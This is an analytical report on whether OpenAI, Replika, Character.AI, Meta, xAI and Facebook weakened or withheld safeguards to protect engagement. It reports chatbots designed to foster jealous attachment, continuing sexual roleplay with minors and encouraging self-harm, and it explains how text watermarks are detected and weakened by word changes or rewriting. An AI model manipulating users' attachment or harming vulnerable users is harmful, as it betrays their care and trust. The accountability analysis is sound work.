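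The number of people at risk is also disputed. Altman wrote that serious problems could arise for a "very small percentage" of users in fragile mental states. After GPT-5's release, Johannes Heidecke's safety team analyzed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users and signs of heightened emotional attachment in 0.15%. With 800 million weekly users, those shares come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Mental health professionals told the reporters that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because people prone to delusional thinking may make up 5% to 15% of the population. That range is an estimate of how many people could be susceptible, whereas OpenAI counted users whose conversations already showed signs of trouble.

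### Code Orange

In October 2025 Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, sent all employees an urgent message declaring a "Code Orange". Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack described it to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to the memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The reporters call the new version "safer" when they paraphrase Turley, but do not quote him using the word. He may have meant only that people found GPT-5 cold.

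OpenAI loosened ChatGPT's restrictions in the same month. Altman announced that the chatbot could be friendlier again because the company had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". Users could choose among personalities such as candid, quirky and friendly. OpenAI also planned to allow erotic conversations for adults, lifting a ban on adult content that it had introduced in 2021 after an internal debate about the companion app Replika. It said it would ask a new council of outside experts how erotica might affect users' well-being.

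OpenAI strengthened other safeguards over the same period. An October update was meant to help the model recognize distress and calm a conversation down. ChatGPT began suggesting breaks in long sessions, OpenAI started searching conversations for talk of suicide and self-harm, and parents could receive alerts about their children. If these measures protected the people at risk, a friendlier tone for everyone else may have reduced safety only slightly, as relaxing a filter that mostly blocks harmless questions does.

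OpenAI had evidence that heavy use and poor well-being went together. In late 2024, its researchers and a team at MIT analyzed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. People who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that ChatGPT harmed them, since lonely or unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often. But it gave OpenAI a reason to doubt that more use always benefits users.

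Meeting a goal for daily active users also doesn't require heavy use, since someone who talks to ChatGPT all night adds no more to the daily count than someone who asks for a recipe. OpenAI could have met the goal by attracting new occasional users or by getting existing users to return more often, as HH had done in its trial.

The Code Orange message is strong evidence that OpenAI saw a usage problem in the new model and that Turley, who was in charge of ChatGPT, wanted it solved within months. It is weaker evidence that the company gave up safety to solve it. In the reported parts of the message, Turley doesn't tell staff to relax any safeguard, and the published account doesn't make clear whether he wrote it before or after Altman announced the changes. Commercial pressure probably contributed to the loosening, since the changes addressed complaints that Turley also raised in the message.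 But without a comparison of the chatbot before and after October, nobody outside the company can say whether the stricter version was safer overall.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o the following February, even though some subscribers were deeply attached to it. This counts against the idea that the company always gives such users what they want. But the retirement probably lost OpenAI much less business than it would have in August, because by February GPT-5 and its successors had been the default for six months.

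### The end of automatic routing

OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a *router*, software that chose which model should answer each question. Simple questions went to a fast, cheap model, while harder ones could go to a *reasoning model*, which works through a problem before replying and can take several minutes. Few people had been choosing reasoning models themselves. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, Altman said shortly after the launch that the router had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers.

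OpenAI ended this automatic switching on December 11, 2025, for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. These users then got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected a reasoning model from a menu. OpenAI kept automatic switching for the more expensive Plus and Pro plans.

There are at least three explanations for the change. According to The Decoder, an anonymous source familiar with the matter told Wired that the router had reduced daily active users because people did not want to wait. This is plausible, but it rests on that one source, and no figure for the loss is public. OpenAI told Wired that feedback from free and Go users showed they preferred the standard chat. In the release note, quoted in Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*, OpenAI wrote that it wanted "to maximise choice". This explains little, because free users could already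 choose a reasoning model.

Cost is the other explanation, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* treats it as the main one. If a reasoning answer costs ten times as much as an instant one, raising the share of reasoning answers from 1% to 7% increases the average cost of an answer by about half. The real ratio is not public, and Altman's percentages may describe users rather than answers, but more reasoning answers clearly mean higher costs. Free users pay nothing toward the extra cost. A cost motive also fits OpenAI's decision to keep the router for the customers who pay most, although those customers may also be more willing to wait for a better answer.

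The rollback is a safety case, and not just an ordinary business decision about free users, because the router did more than improve answers to hard questions. It also sent conversations that showed signs of psychological distress to models designed to handle them. The Decoder reports that the rollback removed this safeguard too. OpenAI justified this by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant now scored better on safety benchmarks.

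OpenAI's answer is relevant but incomplete. If the new fast model handles distress as well as the slower model did, free users lost nothing when the company stopped rerouting them. But comparing the new fast model with an older one does not show whether continuing to send these conversations to a reasoning model would have been safer still. OpenAI would need to compare GPT-5.2 Instant with and without rerouting. If that comparison showed that rerouting was safer, and the company knew it, then a safer version existed. Without that evidence, the first condition remains unproved.

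Usage and cost may well explain why OpenAI ended the router for free users, but they probably do not explain why it also stopped rerouting people in distress. Heidecke's team had found signs of psychosis, mania and strong attachment in well under 1% of users. Sending only people like these to slower models could hardly have had much effect on the number of daily users or the computing bill. OpenAI could in principle have stopped rerouting difficult questions and continued to reroute people in distress. Perhaps it judged the second function unnecessary or preferred to maintain one system rather than two.

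### The watermark that OpenAI did not release

The disagreement over a text watermark began earlier and lasted longer. A watermark can help teachers identify essays that a chatbot wrote, or researchers trace automated propaganda. The people who benefit are often not the chatbot's users, and some users have a reason to avoid the watermark.

A chatbot writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. To add a watermark, the developer replaces the random pick with one that looks random but depends on a secret key. *Watermarking text in LLM outputs* quotes an early outline of OpenAI's scheme, in which the detector adds up a score over short runs of tokens.

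As a simplified example, suppose the model assigns equal probability to "big" and "large". The software uses the key and the preceding few words to give each candidate a number between 0 and 1, then picks the one with the higher number. Each word still appears half the time on average, so a reader notices nothing. Anyone with the key can recalculate the numbers for the words in a text. These average one half in text a person wrote and two thirds in watermarked text, because the higher of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages two thirds.

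Over 200 such choices, the numbers add up to about 133 instead of 100. Chance typically moves the total by only about 4, so the difference is unmistakable. Over 20 choices, the difference is about 3 and chance typically moves the total by 1.3, so the detector will often miss it. Detection also depends on subject matter, because a word carries no signal when it is the only one that can come next, as in many lines of a calculation.

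A few edits weaken the signal only slightly, because each number depends only on a word and its near neighbors. If each number depends on a word and the four before it, replacing a quarter of the words at random leaves only about 24% of the five-word runs unchanged (0.75⁵). The difference over 200 choices then shrinks from 33 to about 8, which is only twice the typical variation. Having another model rewrite the whole passage removes almost all of the signal.

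In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing internal documents and people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had debated whether to release a working watermark for ChatGPT text. The tool had been ready for about a year, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI hesitant to release accurate ChatGPT text detector*. The Decoder reports that insiders put its accuracy at 99.9% when there is enough text.

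Willison (2024), a programmer who quotes the Journal's article at length, recounts that OpenAI had commissioned two surveys in April 2023. In one, people around the world supported by four to one the idea of a tool to detect AI text. In the other, 69% of ChatGPT users believed that such technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it added watermarks and a rival did not.

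Respondents were saying what they would do about a hypothetical feature, so 30% is a poor forecast of how many users would have left. The condition about a rival also matters, because a watermark, like a refusal, would probably reduce a firm's usage less if its competitors had one too. Still, a manager who read the result in 2023 would have expected some loss of usage.

The company gave different reasons in public. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), updated that August, called its text watermarking method "highly accurate" and effective against local changes such as paraphrasing. But it said people could defeat the watermark by translating the text, rewording it with another model, or asking ChatGPT to insert a special character between all the words and then deleting that character. OpenAI also feared that watermarking could stigmatize non-native English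 speakers' use of AI as a writing aid, and that even a low false positive rate would produce many false positives across a large volume of text. It was prioritizing images and audio, where it saw higher risks, and exploring signed metadata as an alternative for text.

These objections vary in strength. Easy evasion makes a watermark much less useful against organized propaganda, but matters less for catching a student who pastes in an answer. The concern about non-native speakers is that the detector would correctly identify text they had written with legitimate help from AI, and that teachers or employers would hold it against them. The detector would not mistake their own writing for a machine's, since a watermark does not depend on writing style. Signed metadata avoids false positives, as OpenAI noted, but is lost when someone copies the plain text into another document.

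According to TechSpot, OpenAI confirmed the Journal's report to the news site TechCrunch and called its approach "deliberate", given the complexities and the likely effect beyond the company. Its public statement did not mention the survey of users. But the Journal, as quoted by DailyAI, wrote that employees had wavered between the company's commitment to transparency and "their desire to attract and retain users".

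Two of the three conditions are fairly well supported. OpenAI had a working safeguard, though its value to the public was open to argument, and it had survey evidence that the safeguard would reduce usage. The third condition, that the expected loss influenced the decision, is probable given the Journal's account, though the loss may not have been the only reason. It is not proved, because no published document records who made the decision or how much the survey counted. This case is stronger than the router rollback because the evidence about usage comes from OpenAI's own survey rather than from one anonymous source.

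### A watermark in the European Union

OpenAI changed its position in October 2026 because the EU's AI Act now requires makers of generative AI to ensure that machines can identify the text it produces. On October 5, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* that it would phase in text watermarks, which it described as an early technology with significant limitations. Over the following weeks, it would add them to eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU. Elsewhere, ChatGPT's text would remain unmarked by default. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) explains that businesses building on OpenAI's models could turn on the watermark in any country.

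OpenAI's published test results for its new watermark, textGrain, partly support its earlier technical objections. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector caught about 80% of 200-token (roughly 150-word) passages on psychology and about 95% of passages twice as long. Detection was substantially lower for mathematics, and it fell to 17% after a quarter of the words were changed. OpenAI said that textGrain did as well as or better than the other approaches it tried. It also reported that models scored about the same on benchmarks with and without the watermark, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), so concern about answer quality is not a good reason to leave it off.

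Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, and ChatGPT wrote 2,000 of them. At the rates for short passages, the detector flags 1,600 of these and 80 essays that students wrote themselves, so about one accusation in 21 is false. If the cheating students change enough words to bring detection down to 17%, the detector flags only 340 of their essays but still flags the 80 innocent ones, so nearly one accusation in five is false. These errors are a good reason not to give every teacher the detector, but a weaker reason not to watermark the text, because a firm can add the watermark and restrict who may check for it. OpenAI does this in the EU, where only researchers and expert organizations that it has approved can use the detector.

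Other developers made different choices. Google uses its SynthID watermark in Gemini and has released the source code for the text version (InfoQ, 2026). In July 2026 it agreed to sign the EU's code of practice on marking AI content (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*). Anthropic also signed the code, and it applies its watermark wherever it offers Claude, though it could have limited it to Europe. *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that all new Claude models released from August 2 would carry the watermark, and that Anthropic would add it to existing models during a transition period. Anthropic was also responding to the EU law, so its choice is not evidence that it would have added a watermark without one.

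OpenAI says it limited the watermark by region because the technology is immature and it wants to learn from use and feedback. The technology is equally immature inside and outside the EU, so immaturity alone cannot explain why OpenAI treats them differently. Trying a new feature in one region is a normal way to learn about it, and this second reason will look sound if OpenAI extends the watermark after a few months. No document from 2026 shows that the company still expects to lose users over the watermark. The loss it measured in 2023 should also have shrunk, because the survey asked about a watermark that a rival lacked, and two of ChatGPT's main rivals now have one.

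OpenAI has been more willing to watermark images and audio than text. It added Google's SynthID to images in May 2026 and to audio in July, and it lets the public check both, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The company says it treats text separately because people can so easily rewrite, translate or edit it. Users may also have more to lose from a watermark on text, because many of them send ChatGPT's words to teachers, employers and clients as their own.

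## What have companion chatbot makers done when safeguards threatened engagement?

Few ChatGPT users showed signs of strong attachment to it, but attachment is the main thing companion chatbots sell. Luka's app Replika, for example, offers basic conversation for free, and in 2023 users could pay $19.99 a month, about $70 a year or $299.99 for life to make the chatbot their partner or spouse and get extras such as voice calls. About half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with it. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 101 users from Reddit groups devoted to the app. These users felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, but less close than to a close relative, and lifetime subscribers felt closer to it than people who paid by the month or year. A safeguard that makes a companion less affectionate, or limits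 how long people can talk to it, therefore takes away part of what they pay for.

### Replika removes erotic roleplay and brings it back

Before 2023, Replika's paying users could have sexual conversations with their chatbots, but some people did not want them. Users had told Vice that their once helpful companions had become "unbearably sexually aggressive", according to Business Insider (2023). *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), which examines users' complaints about the app, includes reports that Replika often continued sexual roleplay after users had said they were minors. Complaints about roleplay were rare in that sample, at 23 (2.9%). Some users also thought the chatbot's affection was a trick to sell them the premium plan.

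On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the maker of Replika, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Luka had 20 days to meet its demands or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. Luka tightened its age checks and, without warning, removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere, so chatbots that had flirted back now replied "let's change the subject".

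Accounts differ on who pressed for the change. De Freitas and colleagues describe it as a response to the Italian order. Eugenia Kuyda, Luka's chief executive, said that neither the order nor investors had anything to do with it, and that she wanted to set safety and ethical standards. *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023) reports her denial and notes that many leading venture capital firms avoid businesses connected with pornography. The Italian order probably mattered, since the removal and the new age checks came soon after it. But it covered only Italians' data, so it doesn't fully explain why Luka changed the app worldwide.

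The removal was a safety measure for minors and for people who had received unwanted advances, but it is harder to defend on safety grounds for adults who had chosen and paid for the feature. Better age checks and a filter on unprompted advances would have addressed the known harms without taking the feature away from those adults.

The sudden change also hurt some users. Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika groups on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before February 3 to 141 a day afterward, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. The negative share of posts grew by about 11 percentage points. That share fell slightly over the same weeks of 2022 and also fell around another Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor a general dislike of updates explains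 the rise.

*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that posts about mental health rose from 0.13% of the total before Replika's update to 0.65% after it. If those shares apply to the 3,072 posts before the update and the 9,721 after, they amount to about 4 posts and 63 posts, respectively. That is a clear increase among very committed users, but it is weak evidence of how many of Replika's 2 million users suffered.

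On March 24, Luka let anyone who had joined before February 1 switch back to the old version. Kuyda wrote that the company could make up for users' loss only by giving them "their partners back exactly the way they were". The next day she told Reuters that a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had switched back, according to *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*. For scale, 3% of 2 million users would be 60,000 people, equivalent to almost a quarter of Replika's 250,000 paying subscribers.

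Luka later denied restoring any erotic roleplay. Business Insider corrected its story on March 30 after the company said it would not support any erotic content. But a Denver customer who considered himself married to his chatbot told Reuters that it became sexual again as soon as he switched.

This was a partial reversal, and Luka made the older version optional. The reversal is well documented, but the commercial motive is not. Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, told Tong that the company had put more emphasis on sexual content once it realized that this could increase subscriptions. Rodichev was running another chatbot company by then, and Kuyda disputed the related claim that Replika had lured users with promises of sex. No public figures show how many subscribers canceled.

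Kuyda's explanation, that the company wanted to undo the distress it had caused, fits the decision fairly well. Luka didn't offer the old version to new customers, who had lost nothing, although a firm that cared only about sales would have had reason to. But offering it only to existing customers would also suit a firm that wanted to keep them while showing regulators that it had changed. OpenAI faced a similar choice two years later, when it gave GPT-4o back to subscribers who missed it.

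### Character.AI and its users under 18

Character.AI, where users create the characters, may have benefited commercially from its first reported safeguard. According to Tong, the company removed pornographic content from the app in early 2023 and soon afterward raised more than $200 million. The company replied that it had never supported such content. If investors were wary of pornography, removing it could have been worth more to the company than the users it drove away.

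*Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, describes users who complained that Character.AI or Replika had tightened its limits on sexual or violent roleplay. They often asked for or recommended alternatives, mostly ones with looser moderation.

Pressure to protect minors grew after Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024, minutes after talking to a Character.AI chatbot. His family sued in October 2024. The company announced changes to keep minors out of sexual conversations on the same day, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Engineers can hardly have designed those changes in a day, so the company had probably been working on them already, but the lawsuit may have affected when it announced them.

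More families sued, including two in Texas who alleged that a chatbot had encouraged self-harm and suggested that killing one's parents could be a reasonable response to limits on screen time. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to leading AI companies about sexualized conversations with minors, and in September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into chatbots' effects on children. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), written by lawyers who advise companies, describes this sequence of events.

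On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25. Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day at first and gradually reduce that limit. It also introduced age checks and promised teenagers other activities, such as making videos and stories with the characters. Edwards (2025), in *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*, puts the app's audience at about 20 million people a month, of whom fewer than 10% said they were under 18. The ban therefore applied to at most about 2 million self-declared minors, plus any others whom the age checks caught. The true share of minors was probably higher, because teenagers have a reason to give a false age.

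Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told Mashable that a backlash from users would not change the decision to ban teenagers from talking to its chatbots. He denied that specific safety concerns had prompted the ban and called it the right thing to do, given how little anyone knew about the long-term effects on teenagers. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company itself gave a slightly different reason, citing questions from regulators. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, welcomed the ban as a "good first step" but objected that the company had kept the design features that make people of all ages dependent.

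Character.AI may have held back a safer version of its app by delaying it. It could have closed open-ended chat to minors in 2024, and the delay kept them on the app for another year. But the evidence that engagement caused the delay is weak. No published memo or test shows that managers considered a ban earlier and rejected it to protect usage. Kentucky, which sued in early 2026, alleges that the company's age limits and filters were ineffective or easy to get around. Even if true, this would not show that the company had decided against better safeguards.

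Character.AI may instead have tried milder measures first and found they weren't enough. Anand pointed to OpenAI's recent acknowledgment that long conversations can become unpredictable, which the company may not have understood a year earlier. Outsiders may never find out which account is right. A trial might have brought out the internal records, but Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the families' lawsuits in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, according to Dawn.

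### Meta and parental controls

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. The state obtained staff emails and messages about Meta's AI companions through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. These records became public on January 26, 2026, and Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes them.

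Meta released the companions in early 2024. That January, Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic companions under 18, which he did not consider "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block the product because "it sexualizes minors". Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried about how teenagers would use the chatbots. If sexual conversation became their main use, he asked, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for"?

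In February, an employee whose name is blacked out relayed the views of chief executive Mark Zuckerberg. Zuckerberg reportedly wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers and, like Sinha and Davis, to stop adults from using underage characters for romance. But according to the summary of a meeting on February 20, he thought Meta should be "less restrictive than proposed". He wanted to let adults have "racier conversation on topics like sex" and to present the policy in terms of "choice and non-censorship".

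Safety staff also wanted parents to be able to turn the chatbots off. In March, one employee wrote to another that they had pushed hard for these controls, but "GenAI leadership pushed back stating Mark decision". GenAI was the group that built the chatbots. In the same exchange, the employees wrote that colleagues were working on romantic chatbots that Meta would allow people under 18 to use.

The documents in the filing contain employees' accounts of Zuckerberg's views, but no messages or memos by him. On parental controls, an employee was repeating what another group had said about Zuckerberg's decision. Managers sometimes invoke the chief executive to end an argument. Still, staff wrote these messages at the time and had no obvious reason to invent a refusal, so the messages are good evidence that the GenAI group turned down the controls. They are weaker evidence of what Zuckerberg said,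 and even weaker evidence of his reasons.

Meta spokesman Andy Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". He said even the selected documents showed Zuckerberg directing that younger users should not have explicit chatbots and that adults should not create underage romantic ones. The documents support both statements, but neither addresses the complaint about parental controls. On that complaint, Meta told Engadget that parents had long been able to see whether their teenagers were chatting with AIs on Instagram, according to *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*. That gives parents much less control than being able to switch the chatbots off.

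Meta changed course after its rules became public. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal standards allowed chatbots to describe a child in terms that showed the child's attractiveness. Stone said that Meta was revising the document and should never have allowed such conversations. In October, Meta announced that from early 2026 parents would be able to turn off private chats with AI characters, but not the general Meta AI assistant (Fortune, 2025). The announcement came about 19 months after the exchange in which employees described the refusal.

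On January 23, 2026, before those controls had reached users, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide, according to Reuters' *Meta halts teens’ access to AI characters globally* (2026). A spokesperson told The Verge that the company was developing new characters and did not want to build the controls twice. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why Meta cut off access to the old characters in the meantime. The New Mexico trial was due to start early the next month, and Meta's lawyers had tried to exclude testimony about the chatbots, according to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026).

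In August 2026, Torrez told Fortune (2026) that New Mexico had gone to court and secured a direct ban on romantic and sexualized chatbot conversations with minors. In October, Meta added supervision to its separate Meta AI app, letting parents see the topics their children ask about but not the conversations (Hutchinson, 2026).

Meta delayed parental controls and, if the meeting summary is accurate, weakened the limits its staff had proposed. The first condition of the three-part test is well supported, because Meta's own safety specialists had recommended the controls. The other two are not, because nobody in the messages Reuters quotes estimates how much the controls would reduce usage or gives usage as the reason for refusing them. Clegg's remark implies that sexual conversation might be popular with teenagers, in which case limits would reduce usage, but he was worried about Meta's reputation.

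Zuckerberg may have sincerely believed in choice, which would explain why he wanted racier conversations for adults, and many people with no stake in Meta would agree with him. But that belief poorly explains refusing parental controls, which would have given parents more choice without restricting adults. Meta might have had another reason, such as wanting to release the product first and add controls later, but it has not publicly given one for the 2024 decision.

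### Grok's looser limits

Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which is built into the social network X. Fortune (2025) reported in February that Grok had fewer guardrails than some competitors, and that Musk said this made it "maximally truth-seeking".

xAI then became more permissive about sex. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, draws on documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. The company had originally told staff who label training material to skip sexual content, so that Grok would not learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025 it had dropped that rule, according to two people. One worker was told they could label AI-generated nude images, and another said the team regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations. Over the same months, two people said, Musk championed a new metric in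 meeting after meeting, "user active seconds", which measured how long people spent talking to Grok.

The reporters also obtained the instructions for Ani, an anime-style companion that xAI released that summer. The instructions told Ani to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". Instructions for other companions called for a connection that would leave users "breathless and wanting more right now". These documents are the strongest in the case because they show that xAI designed its companions to hold people's attention, though they don't show that it rejected a safer design.

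The evidence that xAI loosened Grok's limits to gain users comes mostly from several former employees who spoke anonymously. A Business Insider investigation that drew on more than 30 current and former workers had separately found that xAI designed Grok to be deliberately provocative, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged for NSFW* (2025). But no named insider has said publicly that xAI loosened a particular limit to gain users, and no published document gives that reason.

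The main alternative explanation is that Musk dislikes restrictions on principle. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports that a former employee who complained of "zero safety whatsoever" at xAI also said Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. Musk also argued publicly for a less restricted chatbot before the growth push of mid-2025. Principle could explain why Grok would talk about sex with adults who wanted it, but it explains Ani's jealousy much less well, because that jealousy doesn't give users any more freedom.

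In December 2025, xAI built Grok's image editor into X, where anyone with an account could use it. Two people said safety teams at X had repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Users soon had Grok undress real women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualized images in the 11 days to January 8, 2026, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

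Grok's average daily downloads were 72% higher from January 1 to 19 than in the same part of December, and Musk boasted about its rise in the app stores. This doesn't prove that loose limits attract lasting users, because the scandal gave Grok enormous publicity and many people may have downloaded it out of curiosity and soon stopped using it.

Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, and that xAI fixed faults when users tricked Grok. But xAI added limits as investigations began in California, Britain and the European Union. It restricted image generation to paying accounts, which critics called a way of making money from abuse. It also advertised for more safety staff. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, told PBS that xAI seemed to be adding safeguards gradually under public and regulatory pressure, and that effective safeguards are hard to build because users keep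 finding ways around them.

That difficulty can't explain the change X announced in January. X said it would stop users from creating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing, but only in places where such images are illegal. xAI would do the same in the Grok app. Siddiqui and colleagues found that people in the United States could still make these images in the app. The company had announced a safer version and chosen to withhold it from some users, which is stronger evidence for the first condition than anything in the history of Grok's training. Musk says Grok should obey the law of each country, and that may be the whole reason. But adult choice is a poor defense of restricting the ban to certain places, because the people in the photographs had not chosen to appear in the images.

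## What do Facebook's and Instagram's internal records show?

Outsiders know much more about how Meta makes decisions about Facebook and Instagram than about how any AI developer does about a chatbot. Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal files in 2021, and lawsuits over harm to children have since forced Meta to hand over emails, test results and chat messages. Executives have also had to answer questions under oath.

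Meta's staff make the same kind of decision as a chatbot firm considering a less flattering model. They change a default setting or a *ranking algorithm*, the software that selects and orders the posts a person sees, and then weigh any reduction in harm against any loss of usage. Platformer reported that Meta sharply cut back its internal research after the leak, so the records are probably fullest for the years before it.

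### Posts that users called "bad for the world"

Facebook surveyed users about whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated "bad for the world". *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes the experiments that followed. Staff called them "P(Bad for the World)" and posted the results on Facebook's internal network in November 2020.

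The team first used the survey answers to train a classifier, an algorithm that predicted which posts users would consider bad for the world. It then had the news feed demote those posts so that fewer people saw them. The demotion worked, but it also reduced "sessions", the number of times people opened Facebook, which executives watched closely. The team explained why it tried something else: "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions."

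In the second experiment, the team demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce sessions or time spent. Facebook approved this version.

A broader change can do less, as in this invented example. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 views go to posts that users would call bad for the world. A strong version of the change cuts views of the worst of these posts by 80%. Those posts get 40 of the 100 views, so it prevents 32. A weak version covers posts that get 80 of the 100 views but cuts their views by 20%, so it prevents 16.

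This is the clearest documented case of a firm weakening a safety change to protect a metric. Facebook had a version of the change that did more to reduce objectionable content, but it measured a drop in sessions. Staff recorded at the time, writing for colleagues rather than for a court or a reporter, that they changed course because of that drop.

Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, replied that no change to the news feed was "ever solely made because of its impact on time spent". That may be true, but the three-part test requires only that the loss was one of the reasons. Osborne also said that the people who had talked to the reporters had no authority to make decisions. But the engineers didn't need that authority to weaken the change themselves, presumably because they knew how executives would view a fall in sessions.

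The published account doesn't include the size of that fall. It is also unclear how well the classifier measured harm, since people might call an accurate report of a massacre bad for the world, and hiding such news also does harm. Still, the team judged the stronger version's results good apart from the lost sessions.

### Proposals that ran into politics

Safety proposals at Facebook faced other obstacles besides their effect on usage. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) describes how the company handled proposals from 2017 and 2018. Every significant new safety change to how posts were ranked had to go through a process that staff nicknamed "Eat Your Veggies", which required approval from the policy, legal, marketing and public relations departments as well as from engineering managers.

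One proposal, Sparing Sharing, would have reduced the spread of posts that the most active users disproportionately favored. Someone who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 posts had more influence on the algorithm than someone who did so with 15. The most active accounts were also far more partisan on average, and some were on the site for up to 20 hours a day, which suggested bots or people working in shifts.

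Joel Kaplan, the head of policy, asked what would happen to a Girl Scout troop that shared heavily to promote its cookies, according to people who heard him. He later said he didn't remember the example but had worried about publishers with enthusiastic followings. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg listened to both sides and told the team to go ahead but cut the weighting by 80%, according to people briefed on the meeting.

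Facebook weakened this change too, but the evidence suggests it did so more for political reasons than to protect usage. Its researchers had found more hyperpartisan accounts and publishers on the far right than on the far left in the United States, so even a neutral rule against clickbait affected conservatives more. Conservatives were already accusing the company of bias. Carlos Gomez Uribe, whose team championed Sparing Sharing, said he left out of frustration with executives' narrow focus on how such changes would affect American politics. He had no obvious reason to cite a political motive if the real one was commercial.

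Some staff expected safety measures to reduce growth. In 2018, a team called Common Ground, which worked on polarization, described some of its own proposals as "antigrowth". But the published documents don't show that this expectation determined what happened to those proposals.

Kaplan said he had tried to bring "discipline, rigor and responsibility" to the process. Lindsey Shepard, who helped set up the review, said there were reasonable concerns that overzealous engineers might let their politics influence the site. A company that ranks posts for billions of people needs such a check, but the review also let the policy department stop changes that engineers believed would reduce harm.

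In 2020, according to Roose and colleagues, policy executives vetoed a tool that would have told users when they had interacted with false news, and restricted the use of another that demoted posts that provoked many hateful comments. People familiar with the discussions said the executives feared that both tools would mainly affect the political right. Guy Rosen, who oversaw this work, denied that politics or lost usage had stopped either project. He said the first tool had been less effective than hoped, and that people could abuse the second by posting toxic comments on a page they wanted to hurt. These are ordinary engineering reasons, but outsiders can't tell whether they were the real ones without the test results.

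### Private accounts for teenagers

Instagram's records contain more direct evidence of a commercial motive, but much of it comes from one side of a lawsuit. School districts suing Meta quote internal documents and depositions (sworn answers given before trial) at length in their *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). They give an exhibit number for each quotation, so the quotations are probably real. But the districts' lawyers chose what to quote, and Meta disputes their account.

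Only followers approved by the user can see a private Instagram account's posts. According to the districts' brief, Meta interviewed Instagram users in Los Angeles in late 2019, and almost all of them thought young and new users should start with private accounts. The lead researcher recommended making private accounts the default for all teenagers and letting only people they were connected to tag them, mention them or add them to group messages.

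Meta asked its growth team to estimate the effect of making accounts private by default, and the team calculated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year. According to other internal research, the change would prevent an estimated 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in direct messages. In April 2020, Meta told its well-being researchers that it would not create the new defaults.

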